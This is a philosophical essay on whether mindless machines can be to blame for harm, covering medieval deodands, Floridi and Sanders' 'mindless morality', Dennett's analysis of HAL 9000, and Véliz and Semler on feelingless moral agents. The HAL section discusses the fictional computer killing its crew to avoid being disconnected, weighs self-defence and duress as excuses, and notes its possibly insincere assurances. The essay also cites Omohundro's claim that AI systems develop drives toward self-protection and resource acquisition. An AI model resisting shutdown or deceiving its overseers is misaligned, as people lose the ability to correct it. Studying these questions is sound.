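Until the nineteenth century, an English coroner's jury could declare that an animal or a movable object was responsible for a sudden death. The thing became a "deodand", from the Latin for something to be given to God, and its owner forfeited it, or its value, to the Crown. Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* describes how William Bonefaunt, one evening in thirteenth-century London, stood "drunk, naked and alone" at the top of a stair to relieve himself, fell and died. The jury valued the stair at sixpence. When a seaman named Elyas Ide fell from a mast and died, the jury blamed only his drunkenness and a rope. The jury presumably meant that these two things caused his death, since drunkenness can't be wicked in the way a person can.

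Juries had considerable freedom to choose the object, and they often seem to have chosen it with a person in mind. In 1272, William le Cupere climbed a ladder to work on a church, saw two pigeons in the belfry, went in after them and fell through an opening. The jury declared the ladder a deodand, although he was no longer on it when he fell. According to the record, the local prior was fined for taking the ladder without permission. Kirton-Darling suggests that the jurors somehow connected the prior with the death and that the deodand may have been an informal penalty for poor safety.

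By the nineteenth century, some deodand money was going to the bereaved. In 1825, the widow of a London hairdresser received £50 for the coach and horses that had run him over. When Robert Cocking's parachute failed at Vauxhall Gardens in 1837, it became a deodand, and a fund for his widow successfully applied for it. Other juries wanted to censure the owner, who, unlike the object, could respond to criticism. The Spectator reported an inquest in 1840 on Thomas Wadeson, who had been guiding Sir George Cayley's steam-carriage when it got out of control and ran into a silversmith's shop. The jury found his death accidental but put a deodand of £10 on the carriage to show that it "disapproved, as dangerous, of the use of such carriages on common roads".

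Kirton-Darling doubts that the deodand was a superstition about evil objects, as Victorian writers often described it. He points out that nobody charged the object or put it on trial, as people did with animals on the Continent. The jury was there to explain a death, and could do so without naming a deodand. The evidence seems to support him, since juries gave the price of a coach to the widow as relief, which would have been odd if they had thought the coach was evil.

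Members of Parliament made similar assumptions when they debated abolishing the deodand in 1846. According to Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates, one member defended it as the only "cheap and ready compensation" available to the poor. The Attorney General replied that the amount depended on the value of the object and not on the harm it had done, so a death under an expensive train cost more than the same death under an old cart. Thomas Wakley, who was a coroner himself, complained that the law could fail to penalize the person at fault. A stable keeper might lend an unmanageable horse to a drunken apprentice and go unpunished when it killed someone, while a railway company could lose money over a wheel it had properly inspected. These complaints were about who pays, and nobody in the debate argued that the law was unfair to the animals or objects themselves.

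Some members also cared about deterrence. In the Lords, according to Hansard, Lord Denman called the deodand part of "a barbarous and absurd law" but said it was the only security against deaths from reckless conduct. At the time, an injured passenger could sue a railway, but a dead passenger's family could not. Lord Campbell joked that a railway company would be very sorry to break the Lord Chancellor's leg but wouldn't care if it killed him. He therefore proposed two bills, one to abolish the deodand and one to let families claim damages, and Parliament passed both. Western Australian Legislation's *Deodands abolition (1846) (Imp)* gives the operative words of the first act, which stopped juries from finding any deodand from 1 September 1846.

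Deodands may not have been much of a deterrent. The Spectator argued in 1851 that no penalty a jury was likely to choose would make railways more careful, since each accident already cost them hundreds or thousands of pounds in damaged property. It added that courts had not upheld deodands imposed after steamboat explosions.

None of these practices is good evidence that people have blamed mindless things. Plato's trial cleanses a family, and the deodand supported widows and put pressure on owners. The Athenian court is the most doubtful case, because we don't know what it was for. Kirton-Darling also reports a theory that such proceedings help a community recover from a death by giving it something to condemn and cast out. People might well want to see the torture robot crushed in public for the same reason, and this might even help the victim, but it would not make the robot deserve to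 be crushed.

### Comparing the robot with lightning

The robot still differs from lightning in several ways that seem relevant to blame. The most striking is that it pursues a goal. If the victim rolls to one side, the arm follows him, and if he hides behind a chair, the robot goes round it. Lightning tends to strike tall things, but it doesn't follow a man it has missed. This difference greatly affects how the victim should protect himself, since hiding may only delay the robot, but it matters less to blame. A guided missile also follows its target, and we don't resent it for that. A person's persistence is a sign that he wants something, but if Searle is right, the robot wants nothing, so its persistence is at most a sign of what someone else wanted.

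The robot also adjusts to its victim, hitting harder when he begs, as a storm would not. This would be cruelty in a human torturer, but it doesn't make the robot blameworthy, because the robot only has a rule about the sound of begging. Some natural processes adjust to their victims too. Bacteria can become resistant to the drugs a patient takes, which is a far subtler adjustment, and nobody thinks that they have wronged him. The robot's adjustment does matter to the victim, who may find that the blows slow down when he keeps quiet, though he would be working a control rather than persuading anyone.

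Unlike lightning, a robot has a designer. That matters to whether the designer is to blame, but it doesn't make the robot any guiltier. Suppose a man chains his enemy to a metal post on a hilltop before a thunderstorm, hoping that lightning will strike the post, and it does, killing his enemy. The man has committed murder, but his plan doesn't make the lightning guilty. Design also affects how we should respond when nobody is to blame, because there may be plans to consult, other robots of the same model to recall, and a manufacturer who can afford to pay the victim.

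Finally, feedback can correct the robot. If it gets a penalty signal whenever it hits a person, and its rules change in response, it may stop hitting people. Lightning can't be corrected this way, though we can protect ourselves from it with lightning rods. People who justify blame by its effects on conduct will consider this the most important difference between the robot and lightning, but on Strawson's account there is still nothing to resent. Similarly, people train a puppy not to bite without supposing that it has behaved wickedly.

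How a machine responds to correction could be more revealing than the fact that correction works. Suppose someone told a robot that hitting people is wrong because it hurts them, and the robot then also stopped locking people out in the cold, which nobody had mentioned. It would be acting as if it had grasped a reason, and we would have some grounds to wonder whether it had. If it stopped only the hitting, we would have no such grounds.

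A mindless machine is therefore no more to blame for the harm it causes than lightning is. But we can outmaneuver a robot, retrain it or sue its manufacturer, so it would be foolish to put up with it as people put up with the weather.

### Two landslides

Erosion shows how somebody can be to blame for harm that a mindless process causes. In one version of the example, nobody has ever touched the steep hillside above a cottage. After a week of heavy rain, the soil gives way in the night and kills a man asleep inside. This is a natural evil. His family can grieve, but they have nobody to be angry with.

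In the other version, the landowner has cut down all the trees on the hillside to sell the timber. A surveyor had warned her that their roots were holding the soil in place and that without them it would probably come down on the cottage in a wet winter. She decided the money was worth the risk. The same rain brings the soil down on the cottage, and the same man dies.

In both versions, the soil gets wet, gets heavy and slides, without malice. In the second, the landowner is to blame, because she could have left the trees alone and she knew what was likely to happen if she didn't. She may have had nothing against the man in the cottage, but she cared too little about whether he lived, and his family can reasonably resent that. If the hillside would have collapsed even with the trees on it, she would not have caused his death, though she would still have been reckless with his life.

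Not knowing which night the landslide would happen, or whether it would happen at all, doesn't excuse her, because she knew she was putting the man in serious danger. Similarly, if someone starts a torture robot that can rewrite its own rules, and has good reason to think it will hurt people, its unpredictability is no excuse. If they could not have foreseen anything of the kind, the robot is like the untouched hillside. Designers and commanders of real machines will often be somewhere between these two cases.

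Someone can be to blame for a death in a landslide even if nobody has touched the hillside. If the landowner sees cracks opening in the soil and doesn't bother to warn the man below, the man's death is no longer simply bad luck. Floridi and Sanders observe that natural evil tends to turn into moral evil as people get better at predicting and preventing it. The smallpox virus can't be blamed for a death, but they say any future death from smallpox would be a moral evil, since people now know how to prevent it.

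A real landslide raised the same questions in 1841. Early on Christmas Eve, after heavy rain, soil slipped from the side of a deep railway cutting at Sonning, near Reading, and derailed a Great Western train. The Spectator reported that the passengers, mostly stonemasons and their wives, were in carriages between the engine and a long line of loaded goods waggons. The waggons crushed the carriages, and nine people died.

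Much of the inquest was about whether the company should have foreseen the accident. Witnesses had noticed the soil slipping near the same place a few weeks earlier. The company had repaired that slip and posted a night watchman, but stopped the watch once the repair was finished. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, its engineer, said that a new slip had derailed the train, and that the carriages were safest near the engine because another train might have run into the back. The jurors called the deaths accidental, but they blamed the company for putting the carriages so close to the engine and for not keeping a proper watch. They set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and carriages. The soil had derailed the train, but the law did not allow them to forfeit it because it was part of the land. In any case, their complaint was against the company, which got the deodand overturned and never paid it.

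## A hospital program and HAL 9000

The jurors at Sonning could trace the deaths to a railway company's choices. Harm caused by software is often harder to trace. Teams write the software, managers decide what it should do, other people test it, and parts of it may come from elsewhere, so that nobody is sure how reliable they are. It may also keep changing after its makers have finished with it. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) concluded that we can't always find a human being who is accountable for what a program does, and proposed counting the program itself as a moral agent. Under their "mind-less morality", something can be a moral agent without mental states, free will or responsibility.

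### Levels of abstraction

Suppose we overhear three people discussing something we can't see. Anne says that it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben says that the engine isn't the original and the leather is worn. Carole says that spare parts are expensive but the market value is stable. They are probably talking about a car, Anne as an owner would, Ben as a mechanic and Carole as an insurer. Each pays attention to some features, which Floridi and Sanders call observables, and ignores the others. An observable is a variable with a fixed range of possible values, together with a statement of what it stands for. A level of abstraction is a finite set of one or more observables.

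They think that whether something is an agent depends on the level at which we describe it. If we record only that a thing affects its surroundings, we can't distinguish a person from an earthquake. They therefore add three criteria. An agent must be interactive, meaning that it and its surroundings can act on each other; autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without a direct prompt from outside; and adaptable, meaning that its experience can change the rules by which it changes state. Judged from half a minute of video, a stone meets none of these criteria and a pendulum meets only the second.

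Their most useful example is Menace, a machine made of matchboxes that Donald Michie designed to play noughts and crosses. Each of its roughly 300 boxes stands for a position and contains coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator finds the box for the current position, picks a bead at random and makes that move. After the game, the operator removes the beads played if Menace lost, doubles them if it drew and quadruples them if it won. After enough games it can no longer lose.

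Someone who watches one game can't tell that Menace learns. Over a whole tournament, an observer can see its play improve, so at that level it meets all three criteria and is an agent. But someone who can also see inside the boxes finds that the operator has followed the same instructions throughout and only the number of beads has changed. At that level Menace isn't adaptable, so it isn't an agent.

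The torture robot could be like this too. If it records what makes its victim scream and its methods improve, it is an agent at the level of the victim, who sees only the arm, but not at the level of an engineer who can read the rulebook and the stored symbols. Floridi and Sanders accept results of this kind. They think the appropriate level for commercial software is one at which the code is hidden, because most users can't see it. But it would be odd if a program could stop being a moral agent because somebody published its code.

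They deny that this makes agency arbitrary, because some levels suit a given purpose better than others, for example by explaining more. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't obviously favour the level they need, since the person who can see the beads can explain Menace's moves better than the person in the audience.

### The patient in the hospital

To get from agents to moral agents, Floridi and Sanders imagine watching two carers, H and W, through a security camera in a hospital. Each keeps track of a patient's health, makes its own decisions about things like the temperature of the room, and revises its procedures according to which treatments have worked. Then H kills the patient and W cures her. One of the two is a human being and the other is an artificial agent, and they challenge the reader to say which is which. (The letters suggest that H is the human and that W is a "webbot",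 their word for programs such as email filters. If so, the killer in their example is the human.)

They call an action morally qualifiable if and only if it can cause moral good or evil, and an agent a moral agent if and only if it can perform such an action. Killing and curing are both such actions, so H and W are both moral agents. The program would still be a moral agent if the roles had been reversed and it had killed the patient.

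They use a threshold function to decide whether an agent is morally good or evil. The function combines the values of all the observables at some level into a single value. People set a limit on that value in advance, called the tolerance. The agent is morally good if the value always stays within the tolerance, and morally evil if any of its actions pushes the value over. For a hospital thermostat that monitors patients, the function could measure the gap between how well the patients are and how well they ought to be. For an email filter, it could be the percentage of messages sorted wrongly.

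The camera doesn't record everything that matters to us about H and W. A nurse who meant to poison the patient but picked up the cure by mistake would look just as good on camera as W. Floridi and Sanders allow that we may also want to consider an agent's intentions when we evaluate its actions, and they doubt that anyone can measure everything relevant about a human being. So our inability to tell H from W on the screen doesn't show that they are morally alike, since we may just need to know more about them.

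### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi and Sanders reply to several objections to the claim that a program can be a moral agent. One objection is that a program has no goals. They reply that programs can pursue goals and that we could add this to what the observer sees. Another is that it has no intentional states. They reply that nobody can look directly into another mind, so we should judge agents by what we can observe. A third is that it isn't free. They reply that it could have acted differently if it had chosen differently, but this reply is weak because their opponents doubt that the program chooses anything.

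They take more seriously the objection that nobody can hold a program responsible, and they agree that praising or blaming one would be ridiculous. But they separate identifying the source of a harm from deciding whether that source deserves blame. On their definitions, the source of a harm is accountable for it even if it lacks the intentional states that responsibility requires.

Oedipus is their example of someone who is accountable without being responsible. He tried not to kill his father and didn't mean to marry his mother, but he did both. A search-and-rescue dog can be a source of good in the same way, since it may save a life even though it treats the search as a game. They conclude that HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is accountable for its killings but not responsible for them, provided that it meets their three criteria.

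Floridi and Sanders use "accountable" in an unusual way. We normally call people accountable when we can ask them to explain and justify what they did, and the hospital program needn't be able to do either. Its accountability in their sense is closer to the causal responsibility that lightning has for a fire, except that the source has to be an agent. Their use of "moral agent" is unusual too. The term traditionally refers to beings that can be held morally responsible (Brey 2014), which would make a moral agent that can't be responsible a contradiction. Their own definition avoids this contradiction, and their view is compatible with every reason not to blame the torture robot.

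In place of blame, they propose three measures modelled on what people do to one another. Mild disapproval becomes monitoring and modifying the program, isolation becomes moving it to a disconnected part of the network, and capital punishment becomes deleting it without a backup. None of this is meant as punishment. They note that antivirus software already offers similar options when it finds an infected file. They also review the 1992 code of ethics of the ACM, a professional society for computing, and find that nearly all its guidelines on ethical behaviour make sense for programs. The exception is the duty to improve public understanding, and they aren't sure it's reasonable to expect that of a human software engineer either.

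These are sensible things to do with a dangerous program, and a hospital can do them before anyone has worked out who was at fault. But they don't depend on calling the program a moral agent, since a hospital would also disconnect a faulty pump.

Calling programs accountable risks excusing their designers. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) responds to Floridi and Sanders by using levels of abstraction to show how computers differ from human moral agents. It also asks whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer would no longer be responsible for what it did. Floridi and Sanders's distinction doesn't commit them to saying that it could. They don't treat accountability as a share of the blame, so holding the program accountable doesn't reduce anyone else's blame. A designer who had good reason to expect the patient's death is still to blame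 for it.

### Behaviour and action

The philosopher Deborah Johnson objected in 2006 that computer systems are not moral agents because they lack the intentions that action requires. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri set out her argument and largely agree with it in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (2026). All behaviour has causes, but an action can also be explained by what someone believed, wanted and intended. If a man drinks a glass of milk, we can say that he thought it would quench his thirst. We can't explain a sneeze that way. On Johnson's view, the hospital program's behaviour is like the sneeze. It may have good or bad results, but it isn't an action in the sense that morality is concerned with.

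Floridi and Sanders could reply that they already accept that the program may have no intentions and are using "agent" in a wider sense. They could also repeat that intentions are hidden from observers. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri answer that we never feel other people's pain either, but their pain still matters to how we judge what happens to them. Being hard to detect isn't a reason to leave something out of our idea of moral agency. This seems right, and we can often detect intentions, as courts do when they work out what people intended from what they said and did.

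One could also reply that some machines do have reasons for what they do, but that would mean no longer defending a morality without minds. Dennett makes this reply, and Floridi and Sanders wanted to avoid having to make it.

Carissa Véliz objects that morality is inherently evaluative. On her view, a moral agent has to value things, and it isn't enough to produce results that someone else values. Floridi and Sanders could answer that there is plenty of evaluation in their account, since human beings use their ethical judgement to set the tolerance. But this puts all the evaluation outside the machine. The hospital's staff care whether the patient lives, while the thermostat keeps a number below a limit. So the reply may save their definition, but it grants Véliz much of what she wanted to say about the machine. (She also argues that only beings with feelings can value anything, which is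 a further claim.)

Levels of abstraction have also attracted criticism. According to Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, Johnson and K. W. Miller argued in 2008 that morality already has its own level of abstraction, with its own concepts and criteria. Johnson and Miller think that anyone who chooses a level without those concepts needs an independent reason, and that Floridi and Sanders have none. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* also criticises Floridi and Sanders's use of the three criteria, and describes their moral agents as essentially systems viewed through a particular level.

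Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri add that it is a mistake to infer that something really is a moral agent from the fact that it is an agent at one level of description. A driverless car may look like a decision-maker at some level, but describing it that way doesn't give it any understanding. Floridi and Sanders would probably deny that they make this mistake, because they don't think anything is an agent apart from a level of description. But that reply commits them to saying that the hospital program is a moral agent to the nurses and not to the programmer, and that neither the nurses nor the programmer are wrong.

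A defender of mindless morality might say that these critics are biased towards human beings. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri reply that the link between action and the mind comes from what an action is. They also note that the traditional account excludes many human beings from moral agency, including infants and people with advanced Alzheimer's disease. They prefer to say that machines can have a moral role. A system that gets a driver to fasten his seat belt and an algorithm that removes racial discrimination from lending can both do good without having to be moral agents. This seems better, since it lets us say everything useful that Floridi and Sanders wanted to say about the hospital program without suggesting that the program has done wrong.

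### A chess computer and the guilty mind

In 1981, a malfunctioning robot arm at a Kawasaki factory in Japan pushed a repairman against a milling machine, which crushed him to death. He had not followed the instructions for shutting the arm down. Machines often kill workers, but a Philadelphia newspaper reported this death. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, written in the 1990s, Dennett (2020) suggests that people found it newsworthy because a robot might have a mind, and so might be capable of murder.

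Murder requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind. In the definition that Dennett quotes, this can be a purpose, a belief or "the nonmental state of negligence". Negligence doesn't by itself cover machines without minds, because it is a failure to take care, and we only expect care from someone who could have taken it. Dennett concentrates on purposes and beliefs. He points out that a guilty mind needn't feel anything like remorse, since cold-blooded murderers are still guilty. Mr Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could be guilty of murder. Dennett says that many computer programs already have purposes and beliefs.

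This last claim rests on the intentional stance, which the torture robot's observer could use to predict what the robot will do next. We could predict a chess computer's moves by studying its circuits or program, but it is far easier to assume that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will act accordingly. Dennett calls anything we can predict and explain in this way an intentional system. He thinks that having beliefs and desires is largely a matter of behaving in ways that the stance reliably predicts, so for him the stance is more than a convenient fiction, though the robot's observer may see it as one.

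IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. Dennett insists that Deep Blue won that game, not its designers, because they never found the winning moves. At one point, with its king under fierce attack, Deep Blue used a move to capture a stray pawn, which one of the designers would never have dared to consider. We can congratulate the designers, but only as we might congratulate Kasparov's teachers when he wins.

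Even so, Dennett thinks Deep Blue falls short of having a guilty mind, partly because it deals only with chess. It can't consider cheating, and it could do nothing else wrong on a chessboard. We might blame a grandmaster who refused to lose a game on purpose when losing would save a life, but Deep Blue would have no information about the life at stake.

The other reason is that Deep Blue can't reflect on itself. It has beliefs about pawns but no beliefs about its own beliefs. Dennett calls the ability to have beliefs about beliefs, desires about desires and so on "higher-order intentionality", and he considers it necessary for moral responsibility. Deep Blue avoids searching the same line of play twice, but only because its designers built it that way. It can't notice a bad habit in its own play and decide to drop it. (In his 1996 draft, Dennett admitted that he hadn't found a good source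 on how Deep Blue worked, and asked the book's editor to correct him if he was wrong.)

He doesn't say much about why responsibility requires this, but one reason is that we blame someone for hurting another person partly because he could have considered his desire to do it and decided not to act on it. A machine that can't consider its own desires can't do that. Learning from experience isn't enough, because Menace learns without ever considering whether to play differently. The hospital program may come closer because it revises its procedures, but Floridi and Sanders's criteria don't require it to know that it is doing so.

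### The case against HAL

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Stanley Kubrick's 1968 film, HAL runs a spaceship and talks and plays chess with the crew. When it seems to be making mistakes, the astronauts Frank Poole and Dave Bowman discuss disconnecting it. HAL kills Poole and three crew members in hibernation. Bowman then disconnects it.

Dennett finds signs of higher-order intentionality in HAL's conversation. When HAL says, "I don't think I've ever seen anything quite like this before", it is noticing that something is new as well as reacting to it. It also complains of a suspicion it can't get rid of. Near the end, it assures Bowman that it still has the greatest enthusiasm for the mission, and we can't tell whether it means this. Dennett thinks this uncertainty counts as evidence that HAL has a mind, since only something capable of meaning what it says can be insincere.

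HAL would also need to know enough about human life to understand what it was doing to people. Dennett thought the only practical way to give a machine this knowledge was years of learning in a body among people, and he hoped to see this done with Cog, a humanoid robot then under construction at MIT. Language models have since learned a great deal about human life from text, which counts against this prediction. But Dennett regarded the body as only a practical requirement. He thought a machine with all the same information written in by hand would have the same abilities and deserve the same moral standing. He also set the standard of understanding quite low, since we don't excuse the many people who are bad at imagining what life is like for others.

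He briefly considers whether a man like the one in Searle's room could be running HAL, and answers that the man would be far too slow to keep up with the conversation. He's right, and the same objection would rule out a clerk inside any torture robot that could talk as well as HAL. But the objection is only about speed, so it doesn't settle whether a system with a fast enough clerk would have a mind.

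Having argued that a machine like HAL could be guilty, Dennett considers whether it could plead insanity or brainwashing. Bowman says that nobody can truthfully answer whether HAL has real feelings, but it might have states that shift its attention and set its priorities, as emotions do. If these went wrong, as ours do, HAL would be less responsible. Its training might also have amounted to brainwashing if it left HAL unable to think for itself, which for Dennett means being able to change its mind in response to new evidence and good arguments. The only sign that HAL has lost this ability is that it made a mistake, though it was supposedly incapable of error. Dennett thinks this is weak evidence, because any machine that takes shortcuts to save time will sometimes be wrong.

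Duress is the defence Dennett develops furthest. HAL believed the astronauts were about to put it into an unimaginable state of unconsciousness, so it may have been defending itself. Dennett says disconnecting HAL was assault, not murder, because someone could have put back the memory units Bowman removed. But HAL may not have known this, and its trainers may be to blame for not telling it. HAL may also have thought the mission would fail without it.

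Dennett doesn't reach a verdict. Self-defence has some force as an excuse for killing Poole, who had discussed disconnecting HAL. It is a much weaker excuse for killing the three people in hibernation, who weren't threatening anyone. If HAL killed them for the sake of the mission, it had a reason, but a jury would be unlikely to acquit a human officer who killed his sleeping colleagues for that reason.

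It makes sense to ask whether HAL acted under duress, but not whether lightning did. In Strawson's terms, insanity might exempt HAL, while duress would excuse it. HAL needs a defence only because Dennett has argued that a machine like it could have a will.

### Whether a machine can be evil

Floridi and Sanders can call a machine evil without crediting it with malice, because they mean only that it has exceeded its tolerance. By their definition, an email filter that wrongly sorts two messages in a hundred is morally evil if people will accept only one. Hardly anyone would describe it that way. Such a limit can be very useful to a hospital deciding when to switch a program off, but "unsafe" would be a better word for a program that exceeds it. "Evil" invites people to resent the program, which Floridi and Sanders would think ridiculous.

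Dennett thinks a machine could be evil in the ordinary sense. He quotes Nietzsche's remark that human beings became evil only when their souls acquired depth, and he thinks HAL has some of that depth because it can reflect and deceive. But HAL may not be malicious. Dennett quotes a passage from Arthur C. Clarke's novel in which HAL decides to protect itself without rancour and "without pity". This is closer to indifference than to hatred, but indifference may be enough for blame. So HAL could be guilty of murder without being evil in the way that someone who enjoys killing is.

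Dennett disagrees with Floridi and Sanders about HAL, but neither view makes a mindless machine blameworthy. Floridi and Sanders grant that the machine may have no mind, and they don't hold it responsible. Dennett is willing to hold it responsible, but only because he thinks a machine with HAL's abilities would have a mind. He follows Clarke in treating HAL as conscious. Yet the purposes and beliefs in Dennett's definition of a guilty mind don't obviously require experience, so a HAL that felt nothing might still be a murderer by that definition.

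## Beings that act like people and feel nothing

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that nothing without feelings can be to blame for hurting people, because a being that has never felt pain can't understand why hurting people is wrong. If she is right, a HAL that felt nothing would not be a murderer. Semler thinks a machine with beliefs and desires could understand right and wrong well enough to be responsible without ever having had an experience. Both would say the torture robot isn't responsible if Searle is right that it has no beliefs or desires, since Semler requires both.

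### Moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being that experiences nothing. It complains about the weather without feeling cold and cries at films without feeling sad. Some philosophers argue that if such a creature is even possible, consciousness must be more than the workings of a physical body.

Véliz applies the idea to ethics by imagining moral zombies, which behave just as moral agents do. They give to charity and protect people from injustice, and they also insult, betray and attack people. But they feel no joy when they save a life and no guilt when they end one. Such creatures seem easy to imagine. Their actions would matter a great deal to the rest of us, but she points out that hurricanes can also do enormous harm without being moral agents. She concludes that it doesn't make sense to think of a moral zombie as a moral agent.

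She cares about this because she thinks we already live with something similar. Algorithms help decide who gets a job and who goes to jail, and there is little evidence that they feel anything. She accepts that she can't prove they feel nothing, but she can't prove that about rocks either, and she thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who says that algorithms have feelings. The algorithms she had in mind in 2021 could do some of the same jobs as people, but a moral zombie can do everything a person can, including changing its behaviour when someone argues with it. The moral zombie is a harder case because it lacks only feeling.

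We can reconstruct her argument in five steps:

1. A being is blameworthy for an act only if it can respond to moral reasons.
2. To respond to the moral reasons against hurting someone, a being has to understand what it means to inflict pain.
3. Nothing can understand that without having felt pain.
4. Moral zombies and algorithms have never felt anything.
5. So moral zombies and algorithms are not to blame when they hurt people.

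Many philosophers would accept, as Semler does, that blame requires responding to moral reasons. Moral zombies feel nothing by definition, so the argument depends mostly on whether a being must have felt pain to respond properly to someone else's. Véliz requires only limited experience. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour, and want to relieve her pain, because he has felt other kinds of pain.

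The argument covers only pain. A moral zombie might also break a promise to a dying man who never finds out, and nobody would suffer. To show that it isn't to blame for this either, Véliz needs her broader claim that "entities that do not feel cannot value". For a machine that feels nothing, she says, a value is at most an item on a list, perhaps with a number to show how much it counts. James Moor, who sorted machines by their ethical abilities, allowed that one might work out solutions to ethical problems without being conscious, but Véliz thinks this is impossible.

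### Reasons and instructions

Suppose a robot sees a woman struggling with her shopping and offers to carry it. A person might offer because the bags are heavy and the woman's arms hurt. Véliz says these facts are not reasons for the robot, which is only following an instruction. It doesn't want to relieve her pain and has no idea what aching arms feel like. Véliz makes a similar point about a moral zombie standing on someone's foot. If the person says it hurts, the zombie steps off. But if the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz thinks it is unclear whether it is responding to the reason the person gave.

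She is right to be more cautious about the zombie, where she says "unclear", than about the robot. The zombie will apologise and be more careful in crowds. If someone asks why, it will say that standing on people's feet hurts them. It would pass any behavioural test of whether it responds to reasons, so if it doesn't respond to them, no such test could detect the failure.

Véliz observes that tornadoes also act without human assistance, so a robot's ability to do so doesn't make it a moral agent. Using a list by Nomy Arpaly, she examines eight things philosophers have meant by autonomy and finds that most have little to do with who counts as a moral agent. For example, someone who copies other people and ignores her own convictions is less admirable, but she is still a moral agent. The kinds of autonomy that matter are governing oneself and responding to reasons, and Véliz thinks the first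 requires the second.

One of her examples is an algorithm that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges in the United States by looking in the poorest postcodes for people who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. It doesn't consider whether it is right to prey on them, and it can't resign. Its lack of feeling may not be the reason, since it also doesn't understand what a college is. A program this simple is poor evidence of what a more intelligent one without feelings would be like.

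Véliz anticipates this objection and replies that even a chess program with no other skills could switch itself off in protest if it were morally opposed to playing chess. She also cites Nick Bostrom's thesis that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, so making a machine cleverer won't by itself make it care about anyone. But the thesis also helps her opponents, because it allows a very intelligent machine to have the goal of preventing suffering and doesn't require it to have feelings first.

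Véliz takes her view of motivation from David Hume, who held that beliefs alone can't move us to act morally and that we need sentiments as well. A torturer might believe that his victim is in agony, and that agony is bad, without feeling any inclination to stop. When most of us think about injuring someone, we may flinch as we remember what an injury feels like. She calls sentience the foundation of an "internal moral lab", where we imagine what our actions would do to people before we act.

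On this account, a machine's goals don't motivate it in the way that matters. Steve Omohundro argues that advanced AI systems will develop "basic drives" to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources. Véliz thinks "drive" is misleading here, because a program feels nothing like the pull we feel from hunger and fear. Häggström would presumably call these drives z-desires.

### Acting the part, and feeling shame

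A critic might say that there is nothing more to being a moral agent than acting like one. Véliz replies that machines may never even act like moral agents, because they follow instructions and no set of instructions captures morality. A programmer might tell a robot not to make people cry, as a rough substitute for not making them suffer, but then the robot couldn't vaccinate a child. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but sooner or later the robot would meet a case she hadn't thought of.

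Semler reports that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser similarly argue that robots can't replicate moral judgement because nobody can codify morality. They also suggest that moral judgement may need a felt quality. Semler answers that codifying morality is a problem about programming, not consciousness, and that a machine without consciousness needn't work from a rulebook at all. Moral zombies don't have this problem, because they handle the vaccination case as well as we do.

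Véliz worries that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and use them will escape blame and become more reckless. This is a reason to be careful about calling machines responsible, but it isn't evidence that they aren't responsible.

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma reaches much the same conclusion as Véliz by thinking about what blame is for. He counts dogs as agents even though they can't deliberate about reasons, but not trees, since growing leaves isn't an act. Being an agent isn't enough, however, to make something a proper target of blame. He says praise and censure are rational only as responses to beings that can experience things like pride and shame. This would explain why it seems silly to tell off a vending machine. But we also blame dead tyrants, who can no longer feel shame. Himma could reply that they were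 capable of shame when they committed their crimes. Semler allows that praising a machine to make it happy would be pointless if it couldn't be happy, but she thinks it might still deserve the praise.

Behdadi and Munthe find the debate about artificial moral agents confused and of little practical use. They want philosophers to ask instead how far to include machines in practices that normally assume every participant is responsible. Véliz finds this kind of proposal unsatisfying. She thinks we need to know whether a machine is a moral agent because, if it isn't, somebody else has to take responsibility for what it does.

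### Building a moral agent without consciousness

Semler imagines that computer scientists ask a group of philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it all sorts of sophisticated abilities, but they can't make it conscious. She argues that they could succeed, because the robot would have to be able to act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality, and none of these requires experience.

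The robot would need consciousness in one sense. Philosophers call a state "access conscious" if its contents are available for things like memory and reasoning. A zombie that touches a hot stove feels no pain, but it pulls its hand away and can remember not to do it again, because the information that the stove is hot is available to it. Semler thinks a moral agent obviously needs access consciousness, and denies only that it needs phenomenal consciousness.

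Like Deborah Johnson, Semler thinks that actions depend on beliefs, desires and intentions, which on the standard theory must cause the action in the right way. Desire is the hardest of these for her. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, but she may feel nothing about the marker or about her further aim of sharing what she knows. Some philosophers hold that wanting something is partly a matter of enjoying getting it or looking forward to getting it. Semler replies that if getting what we want causes the pleasure, then the pleasure is separate from the desire, since causes are separate from their effects. This reply is too quick, because a desire might be a tendency to be pleased, which exists before any pleasure does. In that case, a being incapable of pleasure couldn't want anything.

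Everything else Semler gives her robot depends on its having beliefs and desires. She says it is hard to see how something with no beliefs could have moral obligations, and she doesn't defend Floridi and Sanders's mindless morality. Like Searle, she wouldn't blame the torture robot. She also doesn't think cash machines or simple chatbots are moral agents.

The robot also needs moral concepts, such as wrongness, and concepts that come up in moral reasoning, such as pain. For Semler, having a concept is roughly being able to use it accurately, appropriately and flexibly, as people do. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Many concepts don't depend on any particular experience. People understand subtraction without having felt it, and they can know what sandpaper is without having touched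 it.

Pain looks different, because how it feels seems to be the most important thing about it. Semler replies that there is also a third-personal concept of pain, which we use to think about other people's pain. A dentist, for example, can think about a patient's toothache without feeling any pain. A robot could have the same concept. It would know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects people's behavior, and Semler thinks this would be enough for it to know its obligations. Véliz could answer that the dentist has felt pain himself and might not have the concept otherwise.

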